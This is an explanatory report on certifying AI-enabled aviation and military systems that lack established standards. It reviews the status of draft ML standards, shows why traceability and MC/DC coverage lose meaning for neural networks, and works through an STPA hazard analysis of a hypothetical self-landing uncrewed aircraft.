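# Safety assurance of AI-enabled systems that have no established certification standard

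## What safety certification requires and which AI standards are missing

An AI-enabled system has at least one function performed by a component built with AI techniques, usually machine learning. Such components already perform safety functions. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) signed in July 2024, gives the example of airborne collision avoidance, where the newest standards replaced logic designed around scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes a military ground surveillance system that uses machine learning to detect and track people and vehicles on video.

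Before an AI-enabled system flies over a town or is issued to soldiers, someone has to show that it is safe enough. Engineers do this for conventional aircraft equipment by following published standards that the authorities accept. As of autumn 2026, neither civil aviation nor the US military had an established standard for machine-learning components, although several bodies were working on one.

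The running example is a hypothetical uncrewed aircraft that lands itself. Its landing function contains a neural network trained on camera images. The function can continue the approach or abort the landing by commanding the aircraft to climb away (a waveoff). A remote operator supervises over a data link and can also order a waveoff.

### Hazard, risk and assurance

A hazard is a system state that, together with certain conditions in the environment, will lead to a loss, such as a death, an injury or a wrecked aircraft. In the example, one hazard is that the aircraft is descending when it can no longer touch down safely. It will collide with any vehicle standing on the landing area, but if the area is empty, there may be no loss. US military engineers therefore distinguish the hazard from the mishap, their term for the unintended event that causes the harm.

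Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. No aircraft has zero risk, so the practical question is whether the risk is acceptable, which depends on who is exposed. The FAA describes a safety continuum that runs from scheduled passenger flights, which face the strictest requirements, to experimental aircraft and drones. Green quotes a definition from MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, in which the goal is acceptable risk within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time and cost.

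Safety assurance covers all the activities and documents that justify the claim that a system's risks are acceptable. A system can be safe but lack assurance because no one can show that it is safe. Much of the difficulty with trained components is in showing that they are safe. The landing network may well perform better than a human pilot, but its developer may still have no recognised way to prove it.

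Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets the applicable safety requirements. In aviation, these requirements mostly state a result and leave the method open. FAA rules for aircraft systems and equipment, for example, require a system to perform its intended function and introduce no unacceptable hazard. A means of compliance is a method, often a published standard, that the authority accepts for showing that a requirement is met. For airborne software, the usual one is DO-178C. A company that follows it can focus on its product because the authority has already agreed that the method is sound.

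A company can still apply for certification without an accepted means of compliance, but it must agree with the authority on what evidence would be enough for each project. The FAA records these discussions in issue papers and the resulting criteria in special conditions. It expects to generalise from several issue papers to position papers on particular uses, and later to advisory circulars that any applicant can follow. This is a reasonable way to learn, but the burden falls on the first applicants, and the FAA concedes that uncertainty over acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market.

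### A regulator and a military safety office

An aircraft manufacturer takes responsibility for its design, and the FAA examines the evidence to decide whether to approve it. Automation increases the manufacturer's responsibility. If a landing function decides whether to continue an approach, much of the responsibility for that decision moves from the pilot to the designer. The FAA therefore avoids describing AI in human terms. In its view, an AI component can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because it cannot be accountable.

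A military safety office stands in a different place, because it advises its own service on equipment that the service wants to use. The US Army's Aviation and Missile Command (AMCOM) has such an office. Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from that office, explains how the Army clears equipment for its soldiers. The Army calls the procedure materiel release, and Army Regulation 770-3 governs it. It rests on separate certifications for safety, suitability and supportability:

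- The safety certification confirms that the equipment is safe for soldiers when they operate it as intended, in the intended environment.
- The suitability certification confirms that the equipment meets its performance requirements and so fulfils the need for it.
- The supportability certification confirms that the Army can sustain the equipment logistically.

A release can be for demonstration and testing, training, or operations. The safety evaluation covers risks from the system's design, installation, sustainment, operation and environment. Some risk always remains, and a named official has to accept it. Department of Defense instructions define who may do so, according to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, AcqNotes' summary of the Pentagon standard.

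A regulator has more distance from the people who want the product than a service's own safety office does. The safety office is closer to the doctrine, training and missions that will shape how people use the equipment, but it also works under the service's pressures. Mutuel lists accelerated acquisition, continuous software deployment and a loss of corporate knowledge among them. The Army has so far treated equipment risk and operational risk separately. Mutuel expects the two to merge into one composite assessment for AI-enabled systems, with the commands that receive the equipment responsible for monitoring it.

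The split between safety and suitability may also be awkward for trained components. If the landing network fails to detect a truck, it both underperforms and contributes to a hazard. On the civil standard now being drafted, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) comes close to equating safety with performance, describing safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at thresholds. An Army team would probably need to use much of the same test evidence for both certificates.

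AMCOM expects release requests for systems ranging from those that assist a human to those whose decisions a human can override. The example aircraft falls within this range if the operator's override works in the time available.

### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A camera image enters as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds up the products. It then passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The units of the next layer do the same with the results of the first, and so on. The last layer might produce a single number between 0 and 1, which the developers want to read as the probability that the landing area is clear. Engineers choose the number of layers and how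 they connect. The weights start out random, so the output is meaningless at first.

Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, the most common form, developers collect many images and label each one with the right answer, here "clear" or "blocked". Write f(x, w) for the network's output on image x with weights w, and y for the right answer. A formula L(w), called the loss function (unrelated to losses in the safety sense), measures the average gap between f(x, w) and y over the examples. A program then calculates how to change each weight to reduce L and adjusts all the weights slightly, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the slope of L and η sets the size of the step. After many steps the outputs match most of the labels, and the developers check the network on images that they kept out of training. The process produces a list of weights, without anyone writing a rule for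 what a truck looks like.

### Learned and learning AI

Assurance depends heavily on whether the weights change after training. The FAA calls a trained component "learned AI" if it is fixed while in use and changes only through a new release. "Learning AI" keeps learning and changing its behaviour while in use. The FAA chose these terms over the more common "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the Internet.

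Suppose the example aircraft uses learned AI. The developer freezes the weights, assembles the evidence and obtains approval for that version. The developer may later train a better network on images the aircraft records in service, but that network is a new version and needs its own assurance before it flies. The speed of improvement therefore depends on how quickly the developer can assure an update. The ordinary programme for monitoring aircraft in service has to detect any drift from the conditions the developer considered, as it would for any other equipment.

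If an aircraft's neural network adjusts its weights after every landing, the version in use is no longer the one that was examined. Since it is not possible to qualify each version, assurance has to cover the learning process itself, including the chance that the network learns something false from a few unusual landings. The FAA thinks this may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification, and gives it low priority. In 2024 it estimated that harmonised methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years, or 2027 to 2029. It expected AI that keeps learning in operation to remain in early research for more than three years.

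Writers often blur the distinction between learning AI and learned AI. Green lists learning and changing during operation among the challenges of AI, but only learning AI does this. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the public listing of the joint committee behind the civil standard, describes AI systems in general as fundamentally non-deterministic. As a mathematical function, however, a network with frozen weights gives the same number for the same image every time. Predicting what it will do with an image unlike any in its training or test data is harder. Most of the standards work under way concerns learned AI.

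### The state of the standards

The most direct attempt to fill the gap in civil aviation comes from SAE International and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies. They formed a joint committee in 2019 and are drafting a single text under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. A first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee's August 2025 schedule still planned publication for June 2026, but a later EUROCAE listing moved it to 31 December 2026. A companion report of worked use cases has slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. Given these delays, the December date is best treated as a target. The first issue will leave out highly critical functions, so it might not cover a landing function on a large aircraft.

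The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on AI regulation and has published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, to collect comments before it settles the text. The notice contains deliberately generic specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. A second notice is to apply the framework to particular aviation domains. Unmanned Airspace and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) both reported that it would come in 2026, but it was not in the list of recent work that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. EASA released a further issue of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper, in June and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

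The US military has been working on a revision of its own standard, MIL-STD-882E, since at least January 2021. That month, Air Force Materiel Command drafted a successor, to be called 882F, with a covering letter that called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft did not become the standard, and the Pentagon instead chartered a joint working group to consider whether to revise 882E, cancel it in favour of a non-government standard, or replace parts of it. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the group had found 62 gaps and that 882F would go ahead only if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. AcqNotes reports that 882E requires programmes to assess hazards from AI, but Green found no guidance on AI in it. 882E was still the working reference in 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety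 supplement dated 1 May, cites it, and in June a commercial catalogue listed the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is 882E with its first change, as the current edition.

The FAA called its 2024 roadmap a living document and promised periodic updates. The most closely related later document, the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), covers automation in general. The roadmap also scheduled a draft policy statement and a draft policy memo on AI for the end of 2024, and position papers for early 2026. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no open drafts in late September 2026. This is weak evidence that no draft exists, since one could be circulating inside the agency or have closed for comment earlier.

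| Document | Latest known status | Date of that status |
|---|---|---|
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft; publication target 31 December 2026 (EUROCAE) | October 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, published 10 November 2025 (EASA) | September 2026 |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned for 2026 (AIN); no publication known | September 2026 |
| MIL-STD-882F | No publication known; 882E with Change 1 of 27 September 2023 is current (U.S. Air Force) | June 2026 |
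| Successor to the FAA roadmap | None known; Version I dates from 23 July 2024 (FAA) | September 2026 |

For now, safety assurance proceeds case by case. The FAA steers companies towards less critical uses, where a mistake in the method would do less harm. AMCOM has begun to rewrite its own regulation on software system safety, 385-17, to cover AI, because Mutuel judges that Army-wide policy moves too slowly to keep up with the technology. EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant about the intended function, its limits, the human role, the data, the validation evidence and the monitoring in service before discussing a route to approval. The developer of the landing aircraft could start preparing those answers now, without waiting for the documents in the table.

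## Why traditional certification struggles with learned and adaptive software

To show that an aircraft's electronics are safe enough, engineers normally use four standards together:

- ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, from top-level requirements down to individual items of software and hardware.
- ARP4761 covers the safety assessment, in which engineers work out what could malfunction and with what effect.
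- DO-178C covers the development and testing of software.
- DO-254 covers the development and testing of electronic hardware, including specialised chips.

The safety assessment gives each item a design assurance level, from A (a malfunction could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how much of the work in DO-178C or DO-254 the developer has to do. At the higher levels, much of that work consists of people checking other people's reasoning, because testing alone cannot show that complex software is free of dangerous errors. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that this approach assumes that engineers specify the system's behaviour explicitly, but they specify only part of a trained component's behaviour.

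The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee began its work on the new civil standard with a gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), known as AIR6988. The committee compared existing standards with a typical machine learning project to understand how and why those standards, in SAE International's words, "cannot be reliably used" for AI. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. Its concerns include whether the training data are sufficient, how to find unintended behaviour, and how to combine a component that has a statistical error rate with conventional equipment. Following one requirement of the landing aircraft through the process makes these problems clearer.

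### Deriving requirements and tracing the code

Suppose the aircraft must not land on an occupied area. From this, the engineers derive the requirement that the landing system must command a waveoff if a vehicle is on the landing area. They then need requirements for the software that detects vehicles. For a conventional detector built around a laser scanner, a low-level requirement might be to report "blocked" if any point on the landing area is more than 0.5 m above the surface. A reviewer can ask why the threshold is 0.5 m, and the engineers might answer that the lowest vehicle on the site is 1.2 m high and the scanner's error is at most 0.2 m.

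A programmer turns the requirement into a line or two of code, and the engineers record the link in both directions. Reviewers can then follow the links down to check whether every requirement has been implemented, and up to look for code that nobody asked for.

For the camera network, the engineers can write the requirement "report 'blocked' when a vehicle is on the landing area". They cannot reason from it to requirements for the network's inner workings, or show that such requirements cover it, because training produces the weights directly. The FAA therefore describes the links as broken. In effect, the weights are the low-level requirements. The FAA gives the example of a large network with thousands of weights, which perform basic arithmetic and do not trace to any higher-level requirement.

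Part of the chain still applies, because the network runs on ordinary software that multiplies and adds numbers on the aircraft's computer. Engineers can trace this software to the definition of the network, meaning its layers and weights, and show that it does the arithmetic correctly. But the software could meet every requirement of this kind and still fail to detect a truck, because the network itself could be bad.

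The part that still applies also needs extra care. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, with programming tools that may not suit an aircraft, and then convert it to run on a small onboard computer. Rounding the weights to save memory, for example, could change the answer for some images. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the two environments can cause subtle discrepancies. They add that engineers can check whether the converted network matches the trained one only after integrating the software and hardware.

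### Reviewing the design

Reviewers of conventional software look for mistakes in the design and code. This works because, as SAE International and EUROCAE put it, humans design conventional software for other humans, who can explain and audit it. If the 4,017th weight of the landing network is −0.173, neither a reviewer nor the developer has any basis for saying that it should have been −0.171. Running the network on a specialised chip does not solve this problem. The FAA finds that the validation and verification methods in the hardware standard DO-254 also fall short, because people often cannot interpret the weights or the properties of the training data.

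Reviewers can still examine the data, where they would probably find the most serious mistakes. If no training image shows a snow-covered truck, the developer has in effect made a design decision about snow, perhaps without noticing. EASA says that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. Yet the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* finds that current software assurance practices have no provisions for training and test data, so a team could follow DO-178C carefully without checking whether its data covers snow.

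Reviewing data as well adds substantial work to certification. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that, in a discussion at a business aviation convention, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the electric air taxi developer Joby Aviation called data traceability a new assurance challenge. The developer must prove that the data represent the weather, lighting and geometry in which the aircraft will fly. Durand thought this was hard but manageable with rigour and documentation.

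### Measuring test coverage

Under DO-178C, testers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Code that no test reaches may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there. The coverage requirements become stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

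For example, suppose the landing software orders a waveoff if H and (V or O), where H means that the aircraft is high enough to climb away, V that the detector reports a vehicle, and O that the operator has ordered a waveoff. There are eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | H | V | O | Waveoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
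| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in H, tests 1 and 3 only in V, and tests 3 and 4 only in O. The outcome changes in each pair, so each condition affects the outcome on its own. If the programmer forgot about the operator and wrote "H and V", tests 1 and 2 would still pass, and they would satisfy level B for this decision because it would have been both true and false. Test 4 would reveal the mistake. MC/DC is useful here because each condition in the code corresponds to something in the requirements.

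A neural network also runs as code, so engineers can measure its coverage in the same way. Consider a very small network with two inputs and three hidden units. Input x₁ is the strength with which a daylight camera shows an object on the landing area, from 0 to 1, and x₂ is the same for an infrared camera. The hidden units compute:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.5)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
- h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

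The output y is a weighted sum of the three hidden units, and the software reports "blocked" if y is greater than 0.5. Suppose two training runs produce the same hidden units but different output weights. Network P computes y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 2h₃, and network Q computes y = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + h₃.

| Input | x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty landing area | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 (clear) | 0 (clear) |
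| Truck with a warm engine | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 (blocked) | 1 (blocked) |
| Truck with a cold engine | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 (blocked) | 0.25 (clear) |

The code makes two kinds of decision, whether a unit's sum is greater than 0 and whether y is greater than 0.5. Each has a single condition, so MC/DC only requires the tests to produce both outcomes. The empty area turns every unit off and gives "clear", while the warm truck turns every unit on and gives "blocked". These two tests give complete coverage at level A, and both networks pass them. But network P reports an object that either camera shows strongly, whereas Q requires a signal from both, so the aircraft with network Q would land on the cold truck.

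Conventional code would use "or" for one of these rules and "and" for the other. The networks differ only in their numbers, which coverage does not measure. Larger networks have the same problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage.

A careful tester who knew that either camera should be enough would have tried the cold truck, and with only two inputs could also have tried a fine grid of values. Such a grid is not possible for a camera image with a million pixels. Testers of conventional software also try values at and beyond the limits of each input, but every pixel in every photograph lies within its valid range, so those limits do not help them test for snow, glare or an unfamiliar truck. The FAA research plan similarly notes that current practices require comprehensive testing of typical input ranges,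 which are difficult to define for many AI systems.

### Failure modes and harm without failure

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which is part of ARP4761, engineers list the parts of a system, how each can fail, and what would happen next. A valve can stick open or closed, and the engineers can work through both cases. They can also work through failures of the computer that runs the landing network, such as a loss of power or a corrupted number in memory. It is much harder to list the ways an intact network could give a wrong answer. The FAA warns that the network's anomalous behaviour may not be identified, or even identifiable. It suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft, but demonstrating a very low failure rate can require an impractical number of tests.

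The rest of the safety assessment is less affected. Engineers can still ask what would happen if the network reported "clear" when the area was blocked, and set a design assurance level accordingly. The FAA regards this as a usable starting point. But the level determines how thoroughly developers must review, trace and test conventional software, and these activities are uninformative for the network, as shown above.

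An FMEA can also miss accidents in which nothing fails. Suppose the example aircraft is 12 m above the landing area and descending at 2 m per second when a truck drives onto it. To avoid false alarms, the software commands a waveoff only after the network has reported "blocked" for two seconds, when the aircraft is at 8 m. The operator also sees the truck, but the order to wave off takes three seconds to arrive, including reaction time, and the aircraft is then at 6 m. The flight software ignores both commands because its designers disabled waveoffs below 10 m, where they judged climbing away too dangerous. The aircraft hits the truck, although the network, the data link, the operator and the flight software have all performed as intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can address such accidents because it covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

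This can happen with conventional software, but machine learning adds another version of it. A developer cannot realistically require the network to detect every vehicle in every image, so the requirement might be 99.5% of them. A network that misses one vehicle in 200 then meets its requirement even when it misses a truck. SAE International and EUROCAE accept such errors in principle as part of their approach to safety.

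The 99.5% figure also does not show how the errors are distributed. If the missed vehicles are mostly snow-covered trucks, the risk is negligible in summer and high in winter. A second image taken a moment later will not help much, because the network will probably make the same mistake. Engineers could badly underestimate the risk if they treated the errors like random hardware faults and multiplied 0.005 by 0.005 to get the chance of missing the truck twice.

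### Software that changes in use

The discussion so far has assumed that the network's weights stay fixed. Approval normally applies to a particular configuration, meaning a specific version of the software on specific hardware. If the developer changes either, someone has to work out which of the old evidence still applies. When a system keeps learning after approval, its configuration changes without that assessment.

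For example, suppose the aircraft starts with network P, whose three output weights are 2, 2 and −2, and further learning moves them in a straight line towards network Q's weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The weights add up to 2 throughout. On the warm truck each hidden unit equals 0.5, so y stays at 1, and on the empty area y is always 0. An engineer could repeat both tests after every landing, and they would always pass. For the cold truck, however, y falls steadily from 1 to 0.25. Two thirds of the way along it reaches 0.5, and the answer changes from "blocked" to "clear". The original evidence was sound for network P, but it does not reveal this change.

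Aviation faced this problem long before the current interest in neural networks. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes five decades of research on flight controls that adapt to changing conditions. Manufacturers had partly implemented such controls through gain scheduling, in which the aircraft switches between settings that engineers have calculated in advance for different flight conditions. Controls that used learning algorithms had not reached commercial service, and Jacklin blamed the certification process. Adaptation was therefore acceptable when engineers could examine all the settings before flight.

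Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, attributed the problem partly to how standards develop. A standard such as DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, works well in a conservative field because its writers can draw on long experience with earlier systems. Rushby expected it to be less effective where innovation moves faster than people can turn experience into standards. This also applies to learned AI, although authorities can at least gather experience with it one frozen version at a time. The first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard excludes systems that adapt in use.

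### How large the gap is

Some in the industry think regulators could assess learned AI largely with their existing methods. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that regulators should assess the safety of the whole system rather than regulate the model. It says regulators should apply the same safety requirements to a function whether or not it uses machine learning, and introduce new means of compliance only to fill genuine gaps. The association, which represents US manufacturers, expects current certifications to be "largely suitable" for learned AI but accepts that learning AI needs new approaches. In the discussion that Evans reports, Kyle Ford of the avionics company Collins Aerospace said that engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on system safety, however it is implemented.

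SAE International and the FAA find the present software guidance inadequate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also finds it inadequate and attributes the shortcomings to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a web page about its work on machine learning, goes further and rules out relying on traditional design assurance. However, that statement follows a description of systems that keep improving during their operating life, so it is weaker evidence about networks frozen before deployment.

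Some of the disagreement comes from treating rules and means of compliance as the same thing. In its roadmap, the FAA expects its existing performance-based rules to be adequate for learned AI, but says the guidance for software and complex hardware is not. The FAA therefore supports the industry association on the rules, but not on the methods for complying with them.

Europe is also adding rules. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. The AI Act prompted that proposal, so the proposal alone does not show that the older aviation rules had a safety gap.

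Collins has tested the industry's position in practice with its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests a good altitude to the pilot and uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins sent the FAA a paper describing the network, its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. They agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several types of equipment. Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year and the aim was to test the certification path itself.

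The project shows that the existing rules can accommodate a neural network, but also that the existing guidance was not enough, because Collins and the FAA had to work out which new kinds of evidence would be acceptable. They deliberately chose an easy case. The function is at level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage and no check of the source code against low-level requirements, so the hardest problems did not arise. The pilot can ignore bad advice. Collins could presumably compare the network with the conventional algorithm on as many inputs as it liked, whereas the developer of the landing network has no such algorithm for recognising trucks.

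Ford's principle of judging behaviour is reasonable but incomplete. Before approving critical conventional software, authorities expect reviews, traceability and coverage as well as tests of its behaviour, because testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If the developer of a network could omit these because they do not suit it, the network would face the same safety requirement with less evidence. Equal treatment therefore requires new evidence in their place, and someone has to decide what that evidence should be.

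Although the gap analysis shows that the usual evidence loses much of its meaning for a trained component, it does not show that such components are more dangerous than the software they would replace, or that new development processes would fill the gap. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard because it emphasises how to build a network more than how to evaluate the finished one. The FAA is closer to Ford than to the committee on this point, and wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The characteristics include the expected error, the confidence in the output, the sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

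There is also a precedent for adding to the standards without replacing them. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, the 2011 revision made modest changes to the core text and added supplements for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods. The draft machine learning standard similarly keeps the existing system, software and hardware standards and adds a layer for the trained component.

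For learned AI, the evidence supports new guidance more strongly than new rules, but neither side has yet shown what would be enough for the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement on initial guidance for levels A and B, and EASA does not intend to accept machine learning components at those levels at first. If the safety assessment put the landing network at level B, its developer would know the required level of rigour but have no agreed way to meet it.

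## Finding hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on the commands a system can give, which a developer can list even when they cannot list the ways a neural network might go wrong. The analysts state which losses they want to prevent, draw who or what controls the system, work out which commands would be dangerous and in what circumstances, and then look for reasons a person or a piece of software might give them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) teaches the method to engineers who want to try it on a real project, and most of the rules in this section come from it.

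### Accidents and inadequate control

Every hazard analysis assumes something about how accidents happen, and many older methods assume a chain of events. For example, moisture enters a steel tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure and throws out fragments. Engineers can break the chain with a barrier or thicker metal, and if they know how often each event occurs, they can estimate how often the whole chain will. This works well when parts behave the same way together as they do separately. Leveson and Thomas argue that it works less well for systems full of software, because parts that all meet their requirements can still interact in ways that cause an accident. The calculation also requires failures to occur at random with a known probability, which software and human errors do not.

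STPA is based on a different model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, human or automatic, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The system stays safe as long as the commands keep it within certain constraints. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which airlines could not do if each planned only its own flights. A broken part is one way to lose control, so STAMP still covers the accidents that the older methods look for.

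*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out the process's state, and a model of the process. In STPA, this "process model" is whatever the controller treats as true when it chooses a command. A person's process model is their understanding of the situation, while conventional software uses a set of stored values and built-in assumptions.

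NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software had a wrong process model, which recorded the lander as being on the ground while it was still in the air. Every component did what its designers had specified. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and the sensors in its feet registered the vibration, as their design specification allowed. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 m above the surface, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 km/h.

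### Step 1: define the losses and hazards

A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable. It can include a failed mission or a leak of secrets as well as deaths and damage. To find the losses for an Army aircraft, Mutuel lists the people with a stake in it, including commanders, remote operators, maintainers, ground troops and noncombatants, and asks what each group values. Three losses are enough for the example aircraft:

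- L-1: People die or suffer injury.
- L-2: The aircraft is lost or damaged.
- L-3: Property on the ground is lost or damaged.

The analysts then write down the hazards, with the losses each could cause in brackets:

- H-1: The aircraft is airborne with too little fuel to complete a landing [L-1, L-2, L-3].
- H-2: The aircraft is descending when it can no longer touch down safely [L-1, L-2, L-3].
- H-3: The aircraft is flying too close to an obstacle [L-1, L-2, L-3].

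A hazard must be a state of the whole system that its designers can influence and never want. "Strong crosswind" does not qualify because designers cannot influence the wind. "The fuel gauge fails" is a possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook other causes. "Aircraft in flight" could lead to a crash, but it is not a hazard because an aircraft has to fly. "The aircraft is in an unsafe state" is too vague to guide the analysis. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

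The analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. H-1 becomes SC-1, which requires that the aircraft always have enough fuel to complete a landing while it is airborne. They can also write constraints that limit the harm if the hazard still occurs, such as requiring an aircraft short of fuel to come down away from people. Neither constraint prescribes a solution, so the designers can still choose between a bigger tank, an earlier return and a second landing site.

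### Step 2: model the control structure

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Bowers and Thomas, includes a short worked example by Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft that lands itself, such as the X-47B, which the US Navy flew from aircraft carriers. To match it, the landing software in the running example now also aborts when it estimates that the crosswind is too strong, and the operator can now force a landing as well as order a waveoff.

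A control structure is a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The example has the remote operator at the top, the landing software in the middle and the physical aircraft at the bottom. The same information fits in a table:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback and other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Landing software | Request landing, order waveoff, force landing | Fuel state and landing confirmation from the aircraft; wind report from the ground |
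| Landing software | Aircraft | Continue approach, waveoff | Height, fuel state, sideslip, camera images |

The diagram shows functions rather than physical connections, so a command that passes from the operator through a console, a satellite and two radios can begin as one arrow. The arrow means only that the operator can send the command. The analysts examine later whether the command will arrive and whether the software will act on it. They can start with one controller, command and process, and add detail as the design develops.

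Before considering any accidents, the analysts check the structure by asking what information each controller needs to carry out its responsibilities and what feedback would provide it. This check reveals two flaws. First, the landing software is responsible for aborting if the crosswind on the landing area is too strong, but nothing in its row of the table measures that crosswind. The closest measurement is sideslip, the angle between the direction in which the nose points and the direction in which the aircraft moves through the air. Second, the operator is responsible for forcing a landing if the software is about to abort with too little fuel, but no feedback shows the operator that an abort is coming.

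### Step 3: identify unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways this can happen:

- The controller does not give a command that is needed.
- It gives a command that causes a hazard.
- It gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops a continuing command too soon or applies it for too long.

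Thomas's published example covers the waveoff with too little fuel (UCA-2) and the operator who does not force a landing (UCA-5). The other entries complete the table for the running example, on the assumption that a waveoff lasts until the aircraft has climbed to a set height.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveoff (landing software) | UCA-1: The software does not command a waveoff when a vehicle is on the landing area [H-2] | UCA-2: The software commands a waveoff when the fuel is too low for another approach [H-1] | UCA-3: The software commands a waveoff too late, when the aircraft is too low to climb clear of obstacles [H-3] | UCA-4: The software ends the waveoff too soon, when the aircraft is still below the height of nearby obstacles [H-3] |
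| Force landing (operator) | UCA-5: The operator does not force a landing when the fuel is too low for another approach [H-1] | UCA-6: The operator forces a landing when a vehicle is on the landing area [H-2] | UCA-7: The operator forces a landing too late, when the aircraft has already climbed away on its last fuel [H-1] | Not applicable, because this is a single command |

Each entry has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. The context matters most, because a waveoff is usually the cautious choice and only the fuel state makes it dangerous in UCA-2. The context also has to describe the real situation. "When the software wrongly calculates a strong crosswind" would be a cause of UCA-2, which belongs in the next step.

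An unsafe control action belongs in the analysis even if a safeguard already exists. UCA-2 is included although the operator can force a landing, because that safeguard may fail when needed and nobody would deliberately design the software to rely on it. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method for this reason.

They also call the four types provably complete, but that does not ensure that the analysts will think of every context. The heading "Given" does not by itself lead anyone to think of fuel. Analysts can reduce the risk of missing it by taking each hazard in turn and asking how each command could lead to it. Doing this for H-1 leads them to the fuel state. But if nobody had thought of H-1 in the first step, the table could look complete without UCA-2.

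The analysts can now invert each entry to get a constraint on a controller. UCA-1 becomes C-1: the software must command a waveoff when a vehicle is on the landing area. UCA-2 becomes C-2: the software must not command a waveoff when the fuel is too low for another approach. These constraints conflict if a truck drives onto the landing area when the aircraft has too little fuel for another approach. STPA exposes the conflict but leaves the developer to resolve it. The developer might require enough fuel for two approaches at the start of the first, and keep an empty strip nearby as a last resort.

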